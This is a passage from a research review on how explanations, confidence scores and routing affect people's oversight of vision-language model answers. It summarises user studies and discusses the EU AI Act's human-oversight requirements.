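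Restricting the system to the box also made it less accurate. On a large set of questions about documents, it answered 61% correctly, compared with 80% for a similar system that could use the whole page. Users of the explainable system would therefore have about twice as many errors to catch.

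## Explanations and choosing the answer

When people have to answer the question themselves, an explanation can change their answer or make them more confident in the one they already have. The person with the clock photograph saw "noon" and the explanation together, so we can't tell which caused the switch. Suppose they had first seen only "noon", switched to it, and given it a 55% chance, and the explanation had then raised that to 65%. The explanation would have made them more confident in a wrong answer, and an experiment that recorded only final answers would have missed that harm.

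### Accuracy and confidence in matrix puzzles

Cohen and colleagues separated the two effects by showing the model's answer first and the explanation afterwards. Their 27 participants, all master's students with a background in science or technology, worked on matrix puzzles. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver must work out how the shapes change from panel to panel and choose the missing panel from eight options. This is visual reasoning but not everyday VQA, because the puzzles have no photograph or freely worded question, and the difficulty lies in finding the rule rather than recognising what the picture shows.

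Each participant did two blocks of up to eight puzzles. In one block, the answers and written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a VLM from Anthropic. In the other, the answers came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, and the explanations were heatmaps. To make each heatmap, the researchers covered one small square of a panel at a time and measured how much this changed the score of DCNet's chosen answer.

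| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants were more accurate after seeing the model's answer, but their confidence didn't rise until they also saw the explanation. The explanation raised their confidence by 0.2 points on a five-point scale without making them more accurate. Both increases were statistically significant, though the rise in confidence was small. The explanations also didn't help participants catch the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the model was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%.

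The rise in confidence can't be convergence towards the model's confidence scores, because the model displayed none. But the explanations may not account for all of it, since a third look at the puzzle might also have made people more confident. Every participant got an explanation at the last stage, so there was no comparison group that took a third look without one.

### Self-confidence and switching to the model's answer

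Across 206 trials in which the participant's first answer differed from the model's, participants who had rated their confidence at 1 switched to the model's answer 81.8% of the time, and those who had rated it at 5 switched 35.9% of the time. Each additional point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42% (95% confidence interval 25 to 55%).

A 42% cut in the odds lowers the chance by less than 42%. A chance of 81.8% means odds of 4.5 to 1. Multiplying these by 0.58 gives 2.6 to 1, which is a chance of 72%. After four such cuts the chance is 34%, close to the observed 35.9%.

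This analysis accounted for whether the first answer and the model's answer were right, so confident people weren't keeping their answers only because those answers were more often right. The link between confidence and switching did not differ measurably between written explanations and heatmaps, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

Participants had read that the AI was about 76% accurate in the past, a rough summary of 87.9% for DCNet and 62.5% for Claude. The percentages reported for the 206 disagreements imply that the model was right in only 108 of them, or 52%. A model is usually less accurate when a person disagrees with it, because disagreements exclude the easy questions that both get right. Someone who took 76% as the chance that the model was right in a disagreement would therefore have switched to its answer too readily.

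### Text, heatmaps and probabilities compared

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten difficult puzzles each. One group of 20 worked without help. Four other groups of 20 saw the model's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the model was right on six and wrong on four.

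People without help got 24.6% right. The four groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. As in the first experiment, the model's answer accounted for the improvement, and there was no sign that anything shown with it added more.

The largest contrast was in how people handled the model's mistakes. Those who read written explanations replaced 16.2% of its wrong answers with the right one (13 of 80), while those who saw probabilities replaced 37.5% (30 of 80). The group that read explanations also accepted more of the model's correct answers, 84.2% compared with 75.8%. The test across all four groups fell just short of significance (p = .055), and with so few people per group the experiment could have missed a real difference.

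Even if the difference is real, the form of support may not have caused it. The written explanations accompanied Claude's answers and the probabilities accompanied DCNet's, so the two groups were correcting different models' mistakes. One model's mistakes may have been easier to notice. DCNet's probabilities were also often spread over several options, which gave people a visible reason to doubt its answers. Participants rated the probabilities as clearer (4.42 out of 5) than the written explanations (3.50) or the heatmaps (3.43).

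The researchers also applied a simple form of routing by confidence, after the fact, to the answers of the group that saw probabilities. The rule used the model's answer if the model's top option led the next one by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants and 60% for the model. It would have gained 23 correct answers that participants had rejected, and lost five of the corrections they had made.

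The researchers set the threshold before looking at the participants' performance, so they did not tune it to get this result. But nobody worked with the rule, and the researchers applied it to only ten puzzles. One puzzle on the other side of the threshold could have changed the accuracy by several points.

### Why a rationale may help with an argument but not with an image

Cohen and colleagues repeated the comparison with text-only logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The 80 participants were in four groups of 20, and the model, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six of the ten questions. The expert explanations came from an earlier study, which had based them on a published LSAT guide.

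| Shown with the model's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations helped people accept more of its correct answers and correct more of its wrong ones. The group that saw them reached 72.5% accuracy and was the only one to beat the model's 60%. People still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. No group worked without the model, so the experiment can't establish complementarity, where people and the model together outperform either alone.

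One possible reason for the contrast with the puzzles is that a reader can check an explanation of an argument directly against the argument, since both are in words. If the explanation is that the author confuses a cause with an effect, the reader can reread the relevant sentence.

With a puzzle, the reader has to translate the explanation into something to look for in the image. Suppose the explanation is that the number of triangles goes up by one in each panel of a row. To check it, the reader must find the triangles, count them in every panel, remember the counts and compare them with eight options. Someone who skips this work can judge the explanation only by how sensible it sounds. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this translation is demanding for people, though they did not test this.

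The effort of checking an explanation would vary in everyday VQA. A glance at the photograph can confirm that there is a clock on the building. Judging whether the shadows fit a sun at its peak takes longer, and a person who can read the clock needs no explanation. Results from the puzzles may therefore understate the value of written explanations for simple photographs, where each claim takes only a second to check.

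Checking the claims also doesn't show how well the model can interpret images. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers gave the counts in the prompt. An explanation could then contain correct counts that the model might not have produced without that help, and a participant who verified them would have overestimated its ability to count shapes in an image.

The two tasks also used different models and instructions. The researchers asked the model to explain the best option for the puzzles, but to comment on each of the four options for the LSAT, which can give a reader reasons to consider an alternative. They got the LSAT probabilities by asking ChatGPT-5 for them. These were often very high for wrong answers, which may be why they were of so little use. Cohen and colleagues accept that their experiments can't isolate any one cause.

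Some evidence suggests that seeing arguments for and against a model's answer helps people judge whether it is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged a model's answers to text-based exam problems without giving their own. An explanation that only defended the answer raised the share of answers they believed from 57.3% to 66.0%. Arguments for and against left that share unchanged, but people judged correctly more often than with no explanation (60.4% compared with 53.8%). These differences are uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

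### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

Reading an X-ray is closer to VQA than solving a matrix puzzle is, because the question is whether something is present in a picture. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024), 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists each examined 80 chest X-rays. For each image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The system was right 70% of the time.

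Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. A VLM trained on radiologists' reports generated the written explanations. Participants believed they were using four systems, but one network made all the suggestions.

Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, people were less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). Text alone also made people agree with the system more often, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation, which raised accuracy on some images and lowered it on others.

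Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. This is a separate matter from whether the advice was right. An explanation might accurately describe a shadow on the lung, for example, while the suggested disease is not what caused it. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, which gives four combinations:

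| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **More correct explanation** | Convincing: supports good advice | Misleading: makes bad advice look sound |
| **Less correct explanation** | Confusing: casts doubt on good advice | Revealing: exposes bad advice |

Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice, as in the convincing and revealing cases. In those cases, people were 7.1 points more accurate with both text and a heatmap than with text alone, and 4.5 points more accurate than with a heatmap alone. They were also more accurate than with no explanation, by 6.3 points according to one part of the paper and 4.3 according to another. In the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

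The most worrying case was misleading text, where the advice was wrong but the text was relatively correct. People were then about 10% more likely to agree with the system than when they had no explanation. Such text can be true of the image, so He and colleagues' visual fidelity score would not detect it, but their contrastiveness score might.

Unlike in the puzzles, the type of explanation had no clear effect on confidence. When participants thought a finding was present, the share who chose "definitely" over "maybe" did not vary significantly between types. This is a cruder measure than a confidence rating, and it leaves out everyone who answered "not present".

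Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked text alone highest and heatmaps alone lowest, even below having no explanation. They thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. A developer who chose between the two by asking these users would have picked text, which led to more errors when the advice was wrong.

### Adding text to a heatmap of a dog

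In the X-ray experiment, people who saw text and a heatmap handled wrong advice about as well as people who saw only a heatmap. The result was less favourable in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026), where people identified dog breeds with the help of a model's predictions. Some predictions came with only a heatmap, and others with a heatmap and text written by GPT-4o.

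The text made people more confident, especially when the prediction was right, but it did not improve their overall accuracy. More confidence in correct answers could help people tell which of their answers to rely on, but they were also more likely to accept wrong predictions.

The X-ray readers' medical training may have helped them notice when the text and the heatmap didn't match. The source of the text may also matter, because it presumably came from a different model than the prediction did. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which needs access to a network's internal values, and OpenAI doesn't give outsiders that access to GPT-4o. A model given a photograph and a suggested breed can cite the ears, coat or muzzle in support of many similar breeds, whatever led the classifier to its choice.

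### Agreement between photographs and specifications

An interface can also break down the model's advice by type of evidence. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-5.1 assessed each asking price three times: from the photographs, from the specifications and from both together. The third assessment was the overall advice. The 240 participants were in four equal groups:

| Shown to participants | Correct decisions |
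|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and the two separate verdicts | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 63.9% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts, each with an explanation | 66.9% |

The researchers selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time when the two separate verdicts agreed, and also 75% of the time when they disagreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right. People treated it as a good sign anyway:

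| Separate verdicts | Response to the overall advice | Verdicts hidden | Verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Followed it when right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Overrode it when wrong | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | Followed it when right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagree | Overrode it when wrong | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing that the verdicts agreed made people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong. Showing that they disagreed changed almost nothing. (The figures for wrong advice rest on only eight cars with agreeing verdicts and eight with disagreeing ones.)

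On the cars with agreeing verdicts, people followed right advice 9.2 percentage points more often and overrode wrong advice 12.5 points less often. Accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 points, because three-quarters of the advice was right. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 58% of the time (12.5/(9.2 + 12.5)), the gain and the loss would cancel out. With a less accurate model, showing the agreement would lower accuracy.

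The participants' reaction was not unreasonable, since they got no feedback that could have taught them that agreement between the two verdicts was uninformative here. But both verdicts came from the same model, which may have made the same mistake twice, for example by misjudging what a brand is worth. Labelling the verdicts "photographs" and "specifications" on screen can make them look more independent than they are.

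Disagreement may have had little effect because nothing on the screen explained how to interpret it. The explanation for each separate verdict covered only that verdict's type of evidence, and the instructions for the overall explanation ruled out any mention of conflict. The verdict based on the photographs also tended to be that the price was reasonable, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may therefore not have taken a conflict with the specifications very seriously.

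Taken separately from the verdicts, explanations raised accuracy by about three points. With explanations, people followed right advice more often (74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without them) and overrode wrong advice about as often (37.7% compared with 40.0%). But the increase in following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so these results don't clearly show that explanations improved people's judgement.

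### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

The length and wording of an explanation can change people's confidence even when the answer stays the same. The best evidence for this comes from text-only questions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, they then chose their own answer.

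People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities, which participants never saw, reached 0.75 to 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The explanations evidently didn't convey uncertainty that the probabilities reflected.

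In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third type gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident in the model's answer when the explanation was long and least confident when there were no reasons. But the longer text did not help them judge the answer, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

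They also varied how sure the model sounded. People were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those with "I am sure". Each question appeared with all three wordings, shown to different people, so the wording must have caused the difference.

Steyvers and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the wording matched the model's probability. They kept only the responses in which a doubtful phrase accompanied a low probability, a moderate phrase a medium one and a confident phrase a high one. In these responses, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations. Because these responses were selected from existing data, nobody had used a system whose wording was consistently reliable. People might learn to pay more attention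 to such a system.

Yet people's own answers were no more accurate in the selected responses. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge that the questions required, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas keeping the model's answer would have made them right 39% of the time. Doubting the model's answer helps little if people don't have a better one, but when the question is about a photograph, they may be able to find a better answer by looking again.

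### Explaining the verdict or explaining the uncertainty

A phrase such as "I am not sure" gives no reason for the doubt. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving the reason helps. The 208 participants each assessed eight factual claims, again using only text. A language model judged each claim true or false and showed a certainty score. Participants could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on, and then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

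One group read an explanation of why the model reached its verdict, another read which parts of the documents raised or lowered its confidence, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and the score.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

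People who read about the uncertainty used the verdict least often, whether it was right or wrong, but the differences between the groups weren't significant. The type of explanation had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their decisions either.

The explanations of uncertainty were sometimes hard to follow. In one example, the model judged, with 31% certainty, that it was false that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One document had a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation listed the denial as evidence against the claim and the words quoted in the headline as evidence for it. One participant described some of the AI's explanations as "very contradictory".

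The 31% score was easy to misread. The researchers calculated it from the entropy of the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", so it was not the chance that "false" was correct. Anyone who read it that way would think "true" was the more likely verdict. Explaining what lowers such a score doesn't help people much if they misunderstand what it measures.

All three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, probably because they could read the documents. Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved the decisions.

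People who got an explanation looked at less of the evidence. 55 to 57% of them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. The VQA equivalent would be reading the explanation and looking less closely at the image. The X-ray readers spent longer on each case with a text explanation (42.8 seconds) than without an explanation (36.0 seconds), but they may have spent the extra time reading the text rather than studying the X-ray.

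## What this means for human oversight

A human overseer's job is to catch a model's mistakes before anyone acts on them. With the clock photograph, an overseer would have to notice that "noon" is doubtful, check it against the hands of the clock, and replace it with "afternoon". Each step depends on a different kind of confidence and can fail on its own.

People can't look closely at every answer, so they mostly rely on the model's confidence to notice doubtful ones. This fails when the model is confidently wrong. The 85% score next to "noon" would not prompt anyone to check that answer. When almost every score is close to 1, as with the small VLM that Erol tested, no answer stands out.

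Overseers need self-confidence that comes from their own evidence to judge the answer. The viewers who skipped the relevant part of a video and accepted an assistant's false answer were almost as confident as those who had watched that part, so an overseer's confidence doesn't show that they checked the evidence. If the overseer can't see the image, quality scores like those of He and colleagues can replace some of the missing evidence, but another model has to produce them.

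Whether an overseer overrides the model depends on how much weight they give their own judgment and the model's. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, even the most confident people switched to the model's answer in more than a third of disagreements, and some of those switches were probably sensible. A good overseer overrides the model mainly when its answer is wrong, so overriding often is not by itself a sign of good oversight.

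### Reviewing every answer or only the doubtful ones

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 92% right on the 700 where it is confident and 52% right on the 300 where it is unsure. That makes 644 + 156 = 800 right answers, or 80%. Routing sends only the 300 unsure answers to a reviewer. If the reviewer gets 75% of them right, the total rises to 644 + 225 = 869, or 86.9%.

Now suppose the reviewer copies the model's answer on a third of the 300, whether it is right or wrong. They get 52 of those 100 right and 150 of the other 200, and the total is 846, or 84.6%. In general, if a reviewer handles n answers, copies a share c of them at random and is otherwise right with probability r, while the model is right with probability m, the number of additional right answers is

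$$n\,(1-c)\,(r-m)$$

Copying a third of the answers therefore cuts the benefit by a third, from 69 additional right answers to 46. The formula also shows when reviewing does harm. If the same reviewer would get 85% of the 700 questions the model answered confidently right, compared with the model's 92%, replacing all of the model's answers with theirs would lose 49 right answers.

| Arrangement | Answers reviewed | Right answers out of 1,000 |
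|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 800 |
| Review of the 300 unsure answers | 300 | 869 |
| The same, but copying the model on a third | 300 | 846 |
| Review of 300 answers picked at random | 300 | 806 |
| Review of every answer | 1,000 | 820 |

If every score is near 1, no answer falls below the threshold, so nobody reviews anything and accuracy stays at 80%. A developer could instead send the reviewer the 300 answers with the lowest scores, however high those scores are. But if the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, this is no better than picking answers at random, and nearly all the benefit of review disappears.

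Even when routing works well, the reviewer never sees the 56 wrong answers among the 700 confident answers. In the second row of the table, they make up 43% of the 131 remaining errors.

### An early test with objects and birds

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared the two arrangements on image classification. Participants saw a photograph, a model's label for it and the model's confidence, and said whether the label was right. Most groups also saw an explanation. After exclusions, 354 people judged images of everyday things from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and 355 judged images from a set covering 200 bird species. Each person judged 30 images.

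The researchers calculated afterwards what would have happened if the model's label had stood whenever its confidence reached a threshold and a person had judged the rest. Nobody worked with this routing during the study. The researchers chose the threshold using only the model's performance on separate images.

Accuracy here is the share of yes-or-no judgements that were correct, so people got credit for rejecting a wrong label even if they couldn't name the right one. To make the comparison fair, when the model worked alone, its label counted as rejected if its confidence was below a threshold. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, an image classifier that came without explanations.

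| Who judges the labels | Everyday images | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every image | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Model alone | 86.11% | 87.38% |
| People judge only low-confidence images | 88.63% | 87.45% |

For the everyday images, people had to judge only 11.5% of the labels, and the result was 2.5 points better than the model alone. For the birds, routing brought almost no improvement. The average gains across all four classifiers in this comparison were similar to these, at 2.11 points for the everyday images and 0.02 for the birds.

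The first row understates how well full review would work in practice, because half of the labels in the test were deliberately wrong. On the bird photographs, people accepted 89.9% of the right labels and rejected 41.2% of the wrong ones. The model is right on about 86% of bird photographs, and with that mix people would judge about 83% of the labels correctly. This is still below the model's 87.4%, so the ranking doesn't change.

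The selection of images also affects the estimate for routing. When the model's confidence in an everyday image was below 45%, its label was correct in 47 of 455 trials, or 10%. The researchers' figures for the full set of images imply that about 37% of such labels are correct. If people recognised, say, only half of those correct labels, routing would reach a little over 87% accuracy, about one point better than the model alone. The benefit for everyday images is probably real but smaller than the paper reports.

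Reviewers who didn't know birds judged 59% of the low-confidence bird labels correctly. Rejecting all of those labels without looking would have been right about 61% of the time.

Explanations made less difference than one might expect. People who saw explanations marking parts of the bird and the matching parts of similar birds in other photographs rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people without explanations. They also accepted slightly fewer of the right labels (86.0% compared with 89.9%). With routing, the classifier that supplied these explanations reached 86.25% accuracy, below ResNet-50's 87.45%. The classifiers and images differed between the groups, so the difference isn't due to the explanations alone.

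### Overseers who are less accurate than the model

On the everyday images, people improved the answers of a model that was more accurate than they were, because reviewers' accuracy matters only on the answers they are given to review. Reviewers judged 84.6% of the low-confidence labels correctly in the test, whereas rejecting all of those labels would be right about 63% of the time in the full set. Many of the model's mistakes, such as those involving tow trucks, were obvious to people.

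As models improve, fewer of their mistakes will be obvious. The visual puzzles Cohen and colleagues used already give some idea of this, because DCNet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both did far better on them than people working alone. The researchers chose puzzles that are difficult for people, which exaggerates the difference. But newer models have since overtaken Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while people have not become better at the puzzles.

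In a made-up example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right, while a reviewer working alone gets 80.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 78 | 2 |
| **Reviewer wrong** | 17 | 3 |

The reviewer and the model disagree on 19 questions, and the reviewer is right on two of them. If the reviewer always keeps their own answer, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. If they override the model only when they are certain, and they are certain in three disagreements, including the two where they are right, accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. If they are certain in six, including the same two, it falls to 93%.

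The reviewer's self-confidence therefore has to separate their right answers from their wrong ones within the disagreements, which is harder than doing so over all the questions. A reviewer may be sure of most of their 80 right answers and unsure of most of their 20 wrong ones, but the model also got 78 of those 80 right. Their calibration or AUROC over all the questions can look good even if their overrides do more harm than good.

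When a person who is less accurate than the model disagrees with it, they are most likely to be right if they know something the model doesn't. The person who asked where the baby elephants are knows what they meant by the question. A blind person can feel the shape of the bottle or remember buying it. Someone with a rash may know that they changed their soap last week. Better vision would not give the model this information, because it isn't in the photograph.

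A reviewer's extra information has to be useful, however. In the salary experiment by Zhang and colleagues, knowing a person's marital status, which the model lacked, made no difference. A reviewer's confidence also adds little when everything relevant is in the image and the model is better at interpreting it, as when lay people identify bird species. A low-confidence answer should then go to a specialist, or the user should take another photograph.

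Accuracy also counts every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly rejects five harmless labels to catch one mislabelled medicine lowers the model's accuracy, but may still be worth employing.

### Whether people intend to check

Routing and overriding both depend on people checking the answers they receive. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people how they would handle a model's answers about videos. Each participant watched seven short clips of everyday activities and answered a multiple-choice question about the order of events, such as "What happened after the person held the blanket?" They then saw an answer they believed came from an AI system and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4.

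After each clip, participants imagined wanting a summary of a similar video and chose whether to reject the AI's help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate the task fully.

| Trust rating | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |
| All 392 trials | 114 (29.1%) | 230 (58.7%) | 48 (12.2%) |

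Even at the highest level of trust, people chose to verify more often than to delegate fully. But when a person's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they chose to give the AI more control were about 15 times higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). People rated their trust just before choosing, so a wish to appear consistent may explain part of this association.

People also became more willing to hand over control as the session went on. The odds of doing so rose by about 22% with each clip, roughly tripling from the first to the seventh, without a corresponding rise in trust. Chiatti and colleagues treat this as exploratory, because participants may have grown tired, become familiar with the task or felt more comfortable. The effect could go further in a reviewer who handles hundreds of answers a day, but seven clips are too few to show whether it would.

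These were statements of intent, and choosing to verify took no effort because nobody had to check anything. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, people could decide how much of a video to watch, and many answered without watching the relevant passage. The two experiments differ in too many ways to measure the gap between intention and behaviour, but 58.7% is better read as an upper estimate of how often these students would really check.

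The participants are also unlikely to be typical. All were unpaid volunteers from one university in Milan, and most were computer science students. Of the 87 who opened the study, 56 finished it.

The choices can't be divided into good and bad ones either, because the percentages combine eight groups of 3 to 11 people, which differed in the source of the answers and in how the interface presented them. Some groups saw real answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, some saw a mixture that included deliberate errors, and 27 people saw only correct answers that they believed came from the AI. A rejection may therefore have been a sensible response to an error or an unjustified one to a correct answer. The interface showed no model confidence score, so we can't tell from the study whether people would use one to decide what to check.

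Half of the participants also saw an editable graph of the people, objects and actions that the system had identified in the video. Sixteen of these 28 people changed or deleted something in it. Participants who saw the graph were more willing to delegate, but the estimate is very imprecise, and their choices did not match their trust measurably better. Letting people inspect and edit what a system has identified may therefore reassure them without making them better overseers.

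### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

A reviewer who answers before seeing the model's answer has to look at the image, so their self-confidence is based on what they saw. Recording that first answer also lets others check whether the reviewer later gave up a right answer or corrected a wrong one. Developers who want to improve human-alignment through multicalibration also need to know how confident people were before seeing the model's confidence score.

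The main drawback is time. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, X-ray readers took 36 seconds per image without an explanation. At that speed, reviewing 300 answers takes three hours and reviewing 1,000 takes ten, so it makes sense to ask for a full independent answer only on the questions selected by routing.

The evidence on whether answering first reduces over-reliance is mixed, and committing to an answer may also make people defend it when the model is right. Everyone answered first in both Cohen and colleagues' first experiment and the video study, so neither can show what difference it made. The better reason for having reviewers answer first is that it lets an organisation see how they behave, even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

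### Showing scores only when they discriminate

People respond to a displayed score whether or not it is informative, as they did in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues. Developers should therefore test the score before displaying it, using questions like those the system will face. The test needs enough wrong answers to estimate the score's AUROC. A model that is right 80% of the time would give only 40 wrong answers on a 200-question test.

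That test costs money because someone has to supply correct answers, and it has to be repeated for each new model. Displaying even a good score may not help, since scores did not measurably improve decisions in the salary experiments or in Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment. People who saw probabilities with the puzzles gave the highest average trust rating, 4.54 out of 5, but that is not evidence that the probabilities helped.

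A program can use the model's confidence score to decide which answers need review without showing the score to reviewers, who then can't copy it or let it influence their self-confidence. They will still know that the model was unsure, because the program sends them only those answers. The after-the-fact rule that Cohen and colleagues tried suggests that this kind of routing can work, but no experiment described here has compared hidden and displayed scores with the same reviewers and routing.

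Because confident errors never reach the reviewer, a random sample of confident answers should also go to review. In the example with 1,000 questions, checking 50 of the 700 confident answers would take half an hour at the X-ray readers' speed and find about four errors. If the reviewer found 15, the model's confidence would clearly have become unreliable. But a sample of 50 is too small to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 12%.

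### Giving feedback

Feedback has some of the best evidence of the four options. In experiments, it helped people predict a VQA system's failures (Chandrasekaran et al.) and weakened confidence convergence (Li et al.). Ma et al. found that it improved the calibration of people's self-confidence but did not measurably change over-reliance.

The right answers are hard to obtain. A reviewer of X-rays may have to wait weeks for a diagnosis, and someone who describes photographs for blind people may never hear whether a description was correct. An organisation can mix questions with known answers into ordinary work, but answering them takes time away from real cases.

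Feedback also has to cover answers that weren't routed to reviewers, and different kinds of tasks. If reviewers get feedback only on routed answers, where the model is right 52% of the time, they may come to distrust its confident answers too. Biswas and colleagues found that people transfer their expectations from one kind of task to another, so feedback on reading labels could mislead someone about how well the same model identifies plants.

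### Measuring recovery from errors

Overall accuracy can't show whether a reviewer is catching errors. The imaginary Anna and Ben were equally accurate, although Anna followed the model too often and Ben too rarely. An organisation therefore has to measure both how many of the model's errors a reviewer corrects and how many of its right answers they keep. If it measured only corrected errors, reviewers could improve their figures by rejecting more answers.

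Reliable figures require many errors. Each group in Cohen and colleagues' second puzzle experiment faced 80 wrong answers in total, which was too few to settle whether the groups differed. An organisation that wants to assess an individual reviewer would need to collect errors over a long period or add them deliberately. Added errors must resemble the model's real mistakes, because if they are easier to spot, the measured recovery rate will be too high. The organisation also has to make sure that nobody acts on them.

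### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Whether a VLM counts as high-risk depends on its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education and employment, so the same model could fall under the requirement when it assesses job applicants' videos but not when it describes holiday photographs.

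According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider (who puts the system on the market) must supply it to the deployer (who uses it) in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

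These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. The duties will apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. According to the law firm Garrigues, the previous date was 2 August 2026, and the new date for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The regulation also relaxed a more general duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

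The experiments give little reason to think that knowing about automation bias is enough to prevent it. Participants in Cohen and colleagues' first experiment knew that the AI made mistakes, but when it disagreed with them and was wrong, they reached the right answer only about a third of the time. This was partly because they couldn't solve the puzzles, which a warning would not have changed. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments tested a warning about automation bias.

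A warning could also have the opposite of its intended effect. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. In the study by He and colleagues, random scores made people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike, which only looked like a reduction in automation bias.

Similarly, the right to override the model is useful only to someone who can tell when its answer is wrong, even though a button that reverses the answer may satisfy the wording of the law. For visual questions, the reviewer needs the original image at a usable resolution, time to look at it and enough knowledge of the subject. The provider controls the interface, but the deployer decides who reviews the cases and how many they must handle in an hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation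 bias. The experiments support this concern, because people's behaviour depended heavily on the task and on what they knew about it.

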